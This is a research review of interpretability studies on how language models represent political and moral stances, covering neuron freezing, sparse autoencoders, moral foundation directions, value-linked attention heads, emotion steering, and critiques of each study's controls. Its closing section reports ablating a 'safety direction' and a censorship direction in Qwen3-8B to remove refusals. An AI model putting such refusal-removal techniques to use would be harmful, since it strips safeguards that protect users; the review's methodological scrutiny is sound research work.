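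The random control appears in the team's test of a training method called InhibitFT. The method freezes the output weights of the general neurons and then trains the rest of the model on right-leaning answers about one topic. If spillover passes through the general neurons, the other five topics should move less than under ordinary fine-tuning. The team measured spillover as the typical change in stance on those five topics,

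$$R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{t \neq t^*}\big(s_t^{\text{tuned}} - s_t^{\text{original}}\big)^2},$$

where $t^*$ is the topic used in training and $s_t$ is the average stance on topic $t$, between −1 and +1. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Topic used in training | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 |
| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 |
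| Economy | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 |
| Gender | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 |

Freezing the general neurons reduced spillover from every topic, by about half for crime but by only 8% for science. Freezing random neurons didn't reduce it. With the general neurons frozen, the model still moved about as far to the right on the trained topic as it did under ordinary fine-tuning, so freezing them hadn't simply slowed learning.

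Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of about 20% in each model. For three of the four models, that figure matches an average drop of 0.2 on the scale itself. As a share of the original spillover, the reduction is 33% for Llama 3.1 8B and between 35% and 40% for the others, so the method removes more of the spillover than the reported 20%. But around two thirds of the spillover remained, which means that most of it can arise in some other way.

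Part of that route may run through the frozen neurons. Freezing a neuron's output weights fixes what it writes when active, but earlier layers continue to train and can change how active it becomes. The rest of the route presumably runs through the 95% of neurons that stayed trainable, or the attention heads.

Spillover rose again when the team froze too many neurons. They tried eight cut-offs between 2.5% and 25%, and each higher cut-off adds neurons to the general set without removing any. After training on crime, spillover in Llama 3.1 8B fell to 0.433 at a cut-off of 5% but rose to 0.703 at 25%. If spillover happened through these neurons, freezing a larger set that includes all of them should have blocked it at least as well. The team explains that a high cut-off no longer separates general from topic-specific neurons precisely. With the topic-specific neurons also frozen, the model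 may have to learn its new views on crime through cruder changes elsewhere, which would affect other topics too. Whatever the reason, the result fits better with the idea that training can store a stance in many places than with the idea that a stance has a fixed location.

The team also scored the answers for grammar and relevance to the question, and found little change. It didn't test the models' political knowledge, so the experiment can't show whether the general neurons also encode what each side believes.

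### Counting features in Gemma and Llama

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because a model represents more properties than it has neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these properties into features that are easier to interpret. In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare the instruct versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They propose that models differ in "ideological depth", meaning how rich a model's set of political features is and how well it can answer from either side without refusing.

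Gemma and Llama responded to 126 two-option statements from a collection written to detect liberal views, answering as themselves, as a liberal or as a conservative. Some prompts also included arguments for one side. Both models could play a liberal. Gemma could usually play a conservative too, but Llama often refused to, especially on socially divisive topics.

Steering similarly affected Gemma more than Llama. Adding or subtracting a liberal-minus-conservative direction moved Gemma's probability of a liberal answer between nearly 100% and 45%, but Llama's only between 96% and 80%. When Kabir and colleagues steered harder towards the conservative side, Gemma gave more conservative answers, while Llama refused more often. However, Gemma's conservative answers were less consistent on several topics when the prompts included arguments.

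The team then counted features, using dictionaries of about 131,000 features for each model. Across the 126 statements, 18,458 different features became active in Gemma and 4,412 in Llama. For an average statement, Gemma had 7.3 times as many active features as Llama. Kabir and colleagues call these political features, but the count covers every feature that became active while the model read a statement, including any for grammar or punctuation.

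The gap between Gemma and Llama is smaller when counting only features that were more active with liberal answers than with conservative ones. Gemma has twice as many of these as Llama by average strength (334 versus 167) and about 2.3 times as many by how often they were active (368 versus 157).

The team narrowed the lists to 71 features in Gemma and 16 in Llama, then intervened on each feature while the model processed the neutral opening "In my opinion," and measured how much its prediction for the next word changed. Gemma had more features, but at least three quarters of them had practically no effect. Its most influential feature scored 0.88, compared with 0.25 for Llama's, but the average score was about seven times higher in Llama.

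The steering results are more convincing than the explanation Kabir and colleagues give for them, which is that Llama refuses because it lacks political concepts to draw on. Experiments by Nourji, Tam, and Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1 8B has many such concepts. A model that writes conservative talking points when steered, but refuses to answer a two-option question as a conservative, seems to have a policy of declining, which would make its refusals a result of how it routes requests rather than of missing knowledge.

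### Zeroing Gemma's political features

If Gemma can answer from either side because it has a rich set of features, removing those features should make it behave more like Llama. In the second version of their paper, Kabir and colleagues zeroed the 71 features and counted how often Gemma failed to give a usable answer. Across topics, the failure rate was between 0% and 3% before the ablation and between 1% and 17% afterwards.

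| Topic | Refusals and other non-answers after the ablation |
|---|---|
| Abortion | 17% |
| Political and ideological stances | 13% |
| Corporate regulation, gun control | 11% |
| Tax policy | 10% |
| Social welfare, military spending | 9% |
| Civil rights, LGBTQ+ rights, immigration | 8% |
| Traditional values | 4% |
| Climate | 2% |
| Health care | 1% |

The ablation made Gemma refuse more often, as the team expected, but Gemma still answered at least 83% of the time on every topic. The paper doesn't report whether those answers moved left or right, so the ablation may also have changed Gemma's stance. Measuring that change is more important than measuring refusals when testing where stances are represented.

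According to the abstract of the paper's first version, ablating a core political feature in the "deep" model led to consistent, logical shifts in its reasoning on related topics, and only the "shallow" model refused more. The abstract also linked richer features with lower steerability, although Gemma had more features and was easier to steer. In the second version, the deep model refused more, and the team treats this as support for the same theory. Because the theory can accommodate both results, its prediction about ablation isn't very specific.

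Lost capability is still a reasonable explanation for the refusals. When the team steered Gemma towards conservative positions, its answers shifted to match and it rarely refused. If zeroing liberal-leaning features had only pushed Gemma to the right, it should also have given conservative answers and rarely refused. It refused instead, which suggests that the ablation removed something Gemma needed to answer.

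Zeroing 71 features at once may have removed something that had little to do with politics. It disturbs the activation, and the model may then fail to produce a clear A or B for many reasons. The count combines refusals with other non-answers, which makes this harder to judge. Writing "I can't take a position on abortion" is very different from writing a muddled sentence, and only reading the outputs would show which the model did.

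The variation between topics doesn't settle whether the ablation removed trained caution about sensitive subjects. Responses on abortion changed the most, which fits that explanation, but tax policy and corporate regulation were not far behind, and few developers train models to avoid those. Responses on climate and health care barely changed. Some topics may have had as few as three test statements, so some of these differences may be noise.

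Kabir and colleagues do not describe a random-feature control or a test of general ability. A random-feature control would zero 71 other features that are active about as often and as strongly as the ablated ones. If Gemma then refused just as much, general damage would be enough to explain the result. Joad and colleagues ran a similar control when they steered refusal, so such a control is practical. The case for a specifically political loss would also be much stronger if the ablated Gemma answered non-political two-option questions normally.

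### What a sparse autoencoder can miss

Some of the uncertainty comes from the autoencoders themselves. The features don't add up exactly to the original activation, so there is a remainder:

$$h = b + \sum_i f_i d_i + \varepsilon.$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active the feature is, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Zeroing a set $A$ of features changes the activation to

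$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in A} f_i d_i,$$

which leaves $\varepsilon$ as it was. (Some experimenters pass on only the reconstructed part, in which case the ablation deletes $\varepsilon$ too and adds another source of damage.) Training rewards an autoencoder for reconstructing activations accurately with few active features, and not for capturing what matters most to the model's answers. A faint signal that tips an answer from neutral to partisan could easily end up in the remainder. A stance that survives the removal of every political feature might be stored there.

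The number of active features also depends on the autoencoder's training settings. An autoencoder that allows more features to be active at once will show more of them, and one with a larger dictionary may split a single concept such as tax into separate features for income tax, inheritance tax and complaints about tax. Gemma and Llama were measured with different autoencoders, so the 7.3-fold gap between them could come from the models or from the autoencoders. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training autoencoders on both models with the same dictionary size and limit on active features.

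Features can be entangled, as single directions can. Llama's dictionary has about 32 features for every dimension of the residual stream, so most of them can't be perpendicular to all the rest. Subtracting a feature for attacks on welfare could therefore weaken one that the model uses to represent what welfare is.

Feature labels are often uncertain. Kabir and colleagues took theirs from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written descriptions of features. They used GPT-4o-mini to predict a statement's topic from the descriptions of the features it activated, which worked well for Gemma and badly for Llama. They infer that Llama's representations are shallow, but poor descriptions of its features would also produce this result.

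Descriptions of the same feature can differ considerably. In another Llama dictionary on Neuronpedia, one feature is automatically described both as "Conservative politics" and as responding to the names of offices and parties, such as "Prime Minister" and "National Party". Neuronpedia lists a second feature both as "political attacks" and as mentions of parties and partisan organisations. An experimenter who zeroed either feature to remove a stance might only remove the model's ability to detect that a text names a party.

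Another weakness of the comparison is that Kabir and colleagues studied Llama's instruct model with an existing autoencoder trained on the base model. Its features could still steer the instruct model, so the two models must share a good deal. But if post-training added a signal that the base model lacked, such as one that turns a political question into a refusal, the autoencoder would have no feature for it. The signal would end up in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, or spread across features that describe something else. Llama's refusals are the behaviour that the comparison most needs to explain, and they are also where a base-model autoencoder is most likely to fail. The other autoencoder on Neuronpedia was trained on the instruct model and has the same number of features, so researchers could repeat the count with it.

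## Moral foundations and other values

Researchers can also look for stances inside a model by studying moral values. Moral Foundations Theory predicts how its categories relate to one another and to politics, so researchers can compare a model's directions with those predictions.

### One direction for each foundation

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in 14 models. These were the base and instruct versions of seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They started with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence scenes that psychologists wrote to illustrate one foundation each. In one care scene, a girl laughs at another student for forgetting her lines in a school play. GPT-5 mini wrote more scenes in the same style, bringing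 the total to just over 200 per foundation, and experts reviewed the new ones. A panel of 39 raters found the acts in the new scenes about as wrong as those in the originals (3.31 against 3.45 on a five-point scale). Another set of scenes showed people breaking social conventions without doing anything immoral.

Each foundation's direction was the difference of means between its scenes and the convention scenes. To see whether the directions worked on ordinary writing, the team ran the models on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. It compared the readings along each direction with those of non-moral posts, using a standardised Wasserstein distance:

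$$\widetilde{W} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\int \big|F_1(x) - F_0(x)\big|\,dx.$$

Here $F_1(x)$ is the share of the foundation's posts with a reading below $x$, $F_0(x)$ is the corresponding share for non-moral posts, and $\sigma$ is the typical spread within a group. If the two sets of readings differ only by a shift, $\widetilde{W}$ is the size of that shift in standard deviations.

All 35 combinations of a base model and a foundation were separable, with distances between 0.16 and 0.71, but the separation was modest. The median AUC across the base models ranged from 0.562 for loyalty, the least separable foundation, to 0.611 for authority, the most separable (0.5 is chance). Tam's party probe reached 0.945, but it was tested on the same kind of tweets it was trained on, while these directions were derived from invented scenes and tested on Reddit arguments.

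Yu and colleagues also chose the best layer for each combination among those where the difference had the expected sign. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the sign was wrong in 33% of layers on average. Applying the same layer selection to random directions would show how much of the weakest separation comes from the selection.

### One moral dimension or several

Some psychologists argue that all moral judgement comes down to perceived harm. Yu and colleagues interpret their separate directions as support for the rival view that morality has several irreducible dimensions. But stories about betrayal differ from stories about contamination in subject as well as moral content, and a model has to tell subjects apart to predict the next word. Even a model that judged every act by the harm it caused could have separate directions for betrayal and contamination.

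Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained linear probes for six moral foundations, including liberty, in three base models from the OLMo family. Each foundation had 40 sentence pairs, each matching a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, but this means little because each had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training examples. The cosines between the probes' directions are more informative. In OLMo 2 1B they averaged about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for probes for six non-moral concepts, including sentiment, tense and grammaticality.

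The result depends heavily on how the sentences are matched. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted the non-moral concepts with one shared pool of neutral sentences, the average cosine between the concepts' directions rose to 0.53. Each direction then contained the same general difference between the concept sentences and the pool.

An average cosine of 0.26 points to one large moral dimension and several smaller ones. Suppose that all $k$ directions have the same cosine $\bar{c}$ with one another. The table of their cosines then has one eigenvalue of $1 + (k-1)\bar{c}$, for the axis they share, and $k-1$ eigenvalues of $1 - \bar{c}$. The eigenvalues add up to $k$, so with six directions the shares are

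$$\frac{1 + 5 \times 0.26}{6} \approx 0.38 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1 - 0.26}{6} \approx 0.12.$$

The shared axis accounts for 38% of the directions' total squared length, and each of the other five axes for 12%. If the six directions were unrelated, each axis would account for 17%.

Reblitz-Richardson also found that the six directions span five effective dimensions at every layer. This rules out a single moral detector but can't show more, because six random directions also span five, the maximum possible after subtracting their average.

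The shared axis might register emotional intensity rather than moral content, because sentences about cruelty and betrayal are emotionally charged. Sentiment was one of the six control concepts, but Reblitz-Richardson did not test several emotional contrasts with no moral content, which would be a closer control. The size of the shared component also depends on the method. In the first layer of OLMo 2 1B, differences of means had an average cosine of 0.41, compared with 0.22 for the probes.

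The shared component appears early in pretraining. At the start, the average cosine was 0.06 and the probes were at chance. By step 5,000, the cosine had risen to 0.34 and probe accuracy to 97%. By step 36,000, the cosine had fallen to 0.29. The model seems to have quickly learned what moral texts have in common, then separated the foundations a little further.

Because the moral foundations overlap, ablating one will also affect the others. With a cosine of 0.26, removing the care direction would remove about a quarter of the shared signal in a text about loyalty, by the same calculation as for a shared core of refusal.

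### Whether the foundations group as the theory predicts

Moral Foundations Theory divides moral foundations into an individualising group (care, fairness and liberty), which protects individuals, and a binding group (loyalty, authority and sanctity), which holds communities together. Conservatives give the binding group more weight than liberals do, so a model that represents the same two groups might have a political direction that runs from one to the other.

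Neither study found the two groups the theory predicts. Yu and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of foundations on the Reddit posts. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, as predicted, at distances of 0.06 to 0.27. But sanctity was isolated in 12 models, although the theory places it near them. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, sanctity was 0.82 from authority, while loyalty was only 0.07 from authority. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models. Usually, fairness, loyalty and authority were grouped together, while care and sanctity were each separate.

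These distances also weaken the claim of five distinct moral dimensions, since loyalty and authority are barely separate. A poor loyalty direction might explain this, as loyalty was also the hardest foundation to detect on Reddit. Yu and colleagues suggest that training on compliant behaviour may bring fairness, loyalty and authority closer together.

Reblitz-Richardson tested the theory's grouping directly, but the test had little statistical power. Six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value would have been 0.10 even if the predicted grouping had fitted best. In OLMo 2 1B, the predicted grouping never ranked above fourth of the ten. These results do not rule out a small tendency towards the predicted groups.

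In that study, care and sanctity clustered together most often, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to a common theme of protecting the vulnerable. The published cosines suggest they may instead cluster because neither is close to the other foundations. At the last layer of OLMo 2 1B, care and sanctity had a cosine of 0.195, below the average of 0.262, while liberty, loyalty and authority had cosines of 0.35 to 0.42 with one another. If this explanation is right, the two studies roughly agree, even though they used different models, texts and ways of finding directions.

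The categories researchers use may also not match how the models represent moral content. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered OLMo 2 7B's activations for moral sentences without using labels, the clusters barely matched the foundations. Their agreement score was at most 0.032, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

### Dilemmas

Most contested questions involve more than one value, so it matters whether a model builds its representation of a conflict from the values involved. Reblitz-Richardson collected 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more pain. A probe learned to distinguish each type of dilemma from neutral sentences, and its direction $w$ was then compared with the plane through the directions of the two foundations:

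$$S = \lVert P w \rVert^2,$$

where $P$ projects onto the plane. A score of 1 would mean that the dilemma is entirely a mixture of its two foundations.

The average score at the best layer was 0.118, compared with 0.044 for planes through two unrelated foundations. Averaged over all layers, the scores were 0.091 and 0.039. The two foundations contributed about equally. The dilemma directions are therefore partly composed of their foundations, but even at the best layer, on average about 88% of each direction lies outside the plane of its two foundations.

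Much of that remainder could come from noise and differences in style, though Reblitz-Richardson takes it as a sign that the model represents the conflict itself. The dilemmas are short stories while the single-foundation examples are plain statements, and each dilemma direction came from only 16 training pairs. In the same study, directions for the same foundation, computed once from Reblitz-Richardson's sentences and once from the psychologists' vignettes, had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 in OLMo 2 7B, which when squared give an overlap of less than 5%. The vignette directions were rough, with five scenes each, but an overlap of 12% for a dilemma doesn't look small by comparison.

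The study also concludes that the model represents the conflict but has not reached a judgement. The probes couldn't have detected a judgement, because they were trained only to distinguish dilemmas from neutral text. Detecting one would require a probe trained to predict which option the model later chooses.

### What post-training strengthened and weakened

Yu and colleagues compared the foundations in each model before and after post-training. The effects depended on the model family. In Llama 3.1 8B, the distance for care rose by 0.35, and in Mistral 7B, the distance for sanctity rose by 0.25. In Qwen 2.5 7B, all five foundations became less separable, by 0.09 to 0.34. Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed.

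The comparison favours the base models, because the team measured both versions at the layer where the base model did best. Some decline would be likely even if post-training had changed only which layer was best. The increases in Llama and Mistral are therefore more convincing than the decreases in Qwen. When each version used its own best layer, though, Qwen 2.5 instruct models still tended to have lower or similar peaks compared with their base models.

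Post-training also made the directions more consistent in Llama. The share of layers where they had the wrong sign fell from 33% to 4% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 25% to 3% in the 70-billion-parameter one. Yu and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the moral structure and post-training selectively rewires it. Their readings on Reddit posts measure recognition of moral language, so they support this conclusion for recognition but don't show where the instruct models' own moral judgements come from.

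### Steering answers to a moral questionnaire

To test whether the directions affect answers, Yu and colleagues steered all 14 models while they completed the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They scored each item by its expected rating,

$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{5} t \, p(t),$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability of choosing rating $t$. The pushes ranged from −20% to +20% of the usual length of an activation, so that equal settings meant roughly equal disturbances in different models. Over that range, scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models checked.

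In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose roughly linearly with the strength of the push. The exceptions were care and authority in the instruct version of Qwen3 30B. The selection method favored this result, because the team searched every layer for the steepest response among those that were close to linear. The effects were fairly small. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a slope of 1.42, so the strongest push moved its score by $0.2 \times 1.42 \approx 0.28$ points on a five-point scale.

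The main result covers only the matching foundation, so a push that made a model choose higher ratings for everything would also have passed. Subtracting the average change on the other foundations would separate a greater concern for care from a general tendency to agree.

Post-training changed how easily the models could be steered. The slope rose from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral, but fell to between a quarter and a half of its earlier value in the Qwen models. The fall might mean that the direction has less influence on the answer, or that the model has become more certain. Adding a small amount $\delta$ to the log-odds of a rating raises its probability by about $0.25\delta$ if the model gives it 50%, but by only about $0.01\delta$ if the model gives it 99%. Measuring the change in log-odds would remove this effect.

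The team also used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller parts of each direction. For each foundation, it added up the ten features most closely aligned with the direction and steered with the sum. Across four models, this matched or exceeded the full direction's effect in 17 of 20 cases. A few features can evidently match the whole vector's effect on this questionnaire, but they were chosen for their similarity to that vector, so this isn't independent evidence of a moral mechanism. They also did more damage than the full direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the knowledge score fell by about 3.4 points at the strongest settings.

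Some of the features are recognisably moral, such as one in the same Llama model that responds to graphic descriptions of suffering. Others seem to reflect vocabulary. One that GPT-5.1 assigned to authority, with human checks, responds to "assistant" in job titles such as "assistant professor", and one assigned to fairness responds to the quality of scientific studies. None of the confident labels was for loyalty, but steering with the loyalty features still had an effect.

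### What ablation adds

Most of the evidence on moral directions comes from steering experiments. These show that steering along a moral direction can shift a model's answer, but not that the model's usual moral answers depend on that direction.

In a preliminary ablation on OLMo 2 7B, Reblitz-Richardson deleted each moral foundation's direction at one layer and measured the effect on continuations of 48 prompts. The specificity score is the effect on the targeted foundation minus the average effect on the others. It was −0.12 at layer 4 and −0.32 at layer 14, so the ablation weakened the targeted foundation more than the others, especially at the deeper layer.

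This suggests that the model uses the directions when it writes, but the experiment had no random-direction control. Subtracting the effect on other foundations removes damage common to all of them, but without that control it is impossible to tell how large a difference would arise by chance from so few prompts. Directions for ordinary subjects would be a useful second control. Deleting a direction for food would presumably harm text about food more than text about sport, so a selective effect does not by itself show that a direction represents a value.

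Even a well-controlled version of this experiment would not test a stance, because OLMo 2 7B is a base model and the experiment measured its ability to continue moral text. To test a stance, researchers would have to delete the loyalty direction from an instruct model, then check whether the model gives loyalty less weight in its own judgements and whether it can still explain why other people value loyalty.

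### Attention heads tied to particular values

In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled ablation study on values that developers train for, rather than on moral foundations. They looked for attention heads tied to honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness, and to the stylistic qualities of coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a probe on every head to distinguish good answers from bad ones on each dimension, and ranked the heads by probe accuracy. In Qwen3 8B, fewer than 3% of heads exceeded 80% accuracy for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness or coherence.

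They then suppressed the top 15% of heads for each value in six models and compared the results with those from suppressing the same number of random heads. Another model judged the answers. The table gives the share of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers that showed the relevant quality.

| Quality | Unaltered | Random heads suppressed | Value heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
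| Helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Complexity | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Verbosity | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The comparison with random heads makes these results evidence that the selected heads are necessary, at least for honesty, helpfulness and coherence. Results for harmlessness were less consistent. In 2 of 12 comparisons across the six models, ablating random heads did at least as much damage as ablating the selected ones.

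The values are less localised than the 3% figure suggests, because the main ablation removed at least 15% of heads, or about 150 of the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B. The sets of heads for honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness also overlapped substantially, so suppressing the heads for one of these values affected the other two.

Honesty is especially hard to separate from knowledge. Ma and colleagues measured honesty with TruthfulQA, where the honest answer avoids a popular misconception. Heads that distinguish true answers from false ones may carry facts, so a model without those heads could give false answers because it lacks the facts. The team found no change in how well the models predicted two collections of ordinary text, but that test wouldn't show whether the models had lost the relevant facts.

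Steering the same heads had much smaller effects than suppressing them. Steering Llama's honesty heads toward honesty raised its score from 0.61 to 0.64, whereas suppressing them cut it to 0.14. A component can be essential to a behaviour even if steering it barely changes that behaviour, so steering results are poor predictors of ablation effects.

### From moral directions to political answers

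If moral and political stances share a representation, changing one should change the other. Yu and colleagues tested this with a direction from authority to care, which should make answers more liberal. They first applied it to a questionnaire on basic human values developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A push towards care should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. The changes had the predicted sign in 76% of 84 cases. They had subtracted each model's average rating, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the pattern. However, the cases overlap, because one of the six scores is the average of two others.

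The political result was much weaker. The team asked each model to place itself on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). A negative slope in the table means that pushing a model towards care made its answer more liberal, which is the predicted direction.

| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.683 | 0.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −0.593 | 0.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −0.672 | 0.000 |
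| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.156 | +0.061 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.189 | 0.000 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.085 | −0.260 |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.145 | +0.136 |

Only 4 of the 14 models moved in the predicted direction, 6 moved the other way, and 4 did not move. Even the steepest slope corresponds to a change of 0.14 points at the strongest push. Yu and colleagues present the transfer tests as recovering the known link between binding values and conservatism, but the political answers don't support that claim for most models.

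The base versions of the three Qwen 2.5 models all became more liberal, while the instruct versions did not change at all. Yu and colleagues suggest that post-training suppresses statements of political position, which would fit the routing hypothesis. But greater certainty about a stock answer would produce the same result on this measure. Open-ended political questions would be a better test, because training can easily fix the answer to a single self-rating question.

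Moral instructions in the prompt can have clearer political effects. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) gave models an explicit moral profile and then asked for their opinions on Political Compass propositions. With a utilitarian profile, almost all the models moved towards the economic right and the authoritarian end of the social axis. But a prompt can draw on everything a model knows about people with certain values, so these shifts may show only that the model can imitate such people.

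In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, presented at ICML 2026, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues extracted a direction separating deontological reasoning, which judges acts by rules, from consequentialist reasoning, which judges them by results. Steering Mistral 7B with this direction shifted its answers to moral scenarios as intended but had no such effect on either of two political questionnaires. In Gemma 2 9B, steering did not even affect answers to the moral scenarios.

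### Emotions and voting advice

In their main experiment, Hollbeck and colleagues steered emotions. Anthropic (2026) had found directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence what the model writes. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues found similar directions in two open models (*Where Do Models Find Happiness?*). In both models, the main axis of variation among the emotions closely matched how pleasant they are.

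Hollbeck and colleagues steered models with emotion directions while the models answered the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that asks voters about policy proposals and ranks parties by how closely they match the voter's answers. In Mistral 7B, pleasant emotions pushed individual answers to the left and unpleasant ones to the right. The party ranking did not change in any of the 84 steered conditions. Little could be tested in the other two models, because Qwen 2.5 7B kept the same answer on 89% of the proposals and Gemma 2 9B on 95%.

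The team concludes that audits should distinguish positions on concrete policies from partisan identity. But the party ranking may be stable simply because each party's place depends on total agreement over many proposals, so a few changed answers can leave the order intact. The leftward shift may also have a non-political cause. A cheerful model might agree with more proposals, which would look left-wing if more of them came from the left. Reversing the wording of each proposal would test this.

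According to *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, steering models toward joy can also make them show more preferential bias and less awareness of privacy. Emotion directions would therefore be a demanding control for any moral or left-right direction, especially since the axis shared by all the moral foundations may be partly emotional.

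## Political censorship and the knowledge removed with it

Censorship in Chinese-developed models is easier to study than opinions on questions such as the minimum wage, where nobody can mark a model's new answer right or wrong after an ablation. The censorship policy is public and many of the facts are documented, so an experimenter can remove the censorship and check whether the model can still describe the events accurately.

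Ko quotes China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require public services to "adhere to the core socialist values" and forbid content that would "undermine national unity". Censored models contain information that they leave out of their answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses them to test methods for eliciting this information, such as training a model to be honest about unrelated subjects.

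Comparison questions are also easy to write. Frank paired 32 prompts on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party treats as sensitive with 32 prompts of the same structure about Western events. For instance, questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown are matched with questions about the National Guard's 1970 shooting of student protesters at Kent State. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash answered all 64 neutrally, so the wording doesn't force a slanted answer.

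The test is imperfect because a model can also pick up official wording from ordinary Chinese text. In 740,000 Chinese web documents, Ko found that passages about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often in simplified characters, the mainland's script, as in traditional ones. NVIDIA's Bolt, an American model, answered yes to "Taiwan is part of the PRC" with a probability of 0.91 in simplified characters and 0.06 in traditional ones. A slanted answer in Chinese may therefore come from pretraining rather than from a policy the developer added later.

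### Wrong events in Qwen3-8B

Frank ran ablations on four models: Qwen3-8B, GLM-4-9B, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini as a Western control. The political direction was the difference between a model's mean activations on 24 sensitive questions and on 24 ordinary ones. For comparison, Frank also ablated a safety direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests.

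The experiment on Qwen3-8B covered five strengths and 12 layers. The table sorts 144 of the resulting answers by content, pooling all strengths.

| Answer | Political direction ablated (96 answers) | Safety direction ablated (48 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Generic text that lost the topic | 14% | 2% |
| Garbled | 19% | 15% |
| Refusal | 0% | 35% |
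| Evasion | 1% | 23% |
| Partly factual | 0% | 13% |
| Accurate | 1% | 0% |

With the political direction ablated, Qwen described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. It described Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, in which Mao invited criticism of the Party and then punished the critics. Frank concludes that Qwen stores its censorship signal together with facts about the topic, so removing one removes the other. Frank reports that 72% of the answers had a wrong event or date, but those two categories add up to 59%, and the total reaches 72% only if generic answers are included.

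### Removal or reversal

Every strength in this experiment was between 2 and 20, so each one reversed the component along the direction instead of deleting it.

That could damage Qwen's grasp of the facts even if the direction contained none. Let $c$ be the cosine between the activation and the direction. The length of the edited activation is then

$$\lVert h' \rVert = \lVert h \rVert \sqrt{1 + \alpha(\alpha - 2)\,c^2}.$$

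At $\alpha = 2$ the activation's length doesn't change. But if $c$ were 0.3, an invented value, the activation would become 2.3 times as long at $\alpha = 8$ and 5.8 times as long at $\alpha = 20$. Qwen rescales each activation to a standard size before its heads and neurons process it, so everything perpendicular to the political direction would shrink to 43% of its normal size at $\alpha = 8$ and 17% at $\alpha = 20$. This could weaken information about an event's place and date along with everything else, which would also help explain the garbled answers.

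This explanation also fits the substituted events, Pearl Harbor and Waterloo, which are both famous and took place outside China. The direction points from ordinary questions to sensitive ones, but the two sets also differ in subject, so a strong push backwards should move the model towards some other subject.

Breaking the results down by strength would help to separate entanglement from overshoot. If wrong events were already common at the lowest strength, entanglement would be more likely. But the reported results are inconsistent. Frank writes that most refusals persisted at a strength of 2, yet none of the 96 pooled answers is a refusal, so it's unclear how many of those answers came from the lower strengths.

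### How much the safety comparison settles

Frank's main evidence that the damage is specific to the political direction is that ablating the safety direction at the same strengths produced no wrong events. But the same strength can change an activation by different amounts, because the edit subtracts a multiple of the activation's own component along the ablated direction. A question about Tiananmen should have a large component along a direction built from such questions, and perhaps only a small one along a direction built from requests about violence and hacking. If $c$ is 0.05 for the safety direction, a strength of 8 lengthens the activation by only 6%.

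The model also had fewer chances to name a wrong event after the safety ablation, because 58% of its answers were refusals or evasions. None of its answers was fully accurate. The safety direction was probably poor, because it seems to have come from only eight pairs of prompts. When Frank re-estimated it from 120 pairs, the new direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 to 0.44 with the original.

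Six of the 48 answers were partly factual after the safety ablation, compared with none of the 96 after the political one, so the political direction probably does carry more information about the topic than the safety direction.

Frank also ablated directions for sentiment and formality and a random direction, but checked only whether this changed refusals and propaganda, not whether it made answers describe the wrong events. A better control would be a random direction that changes the activation by the same amount as the political one. In another check, Frank removed from the political direction whatever it shared with mathematics, coding, reasoning, writing and safety, and Qwen still gave wrong answers. That check didn't include historical knowledge, which is what the claim is about.

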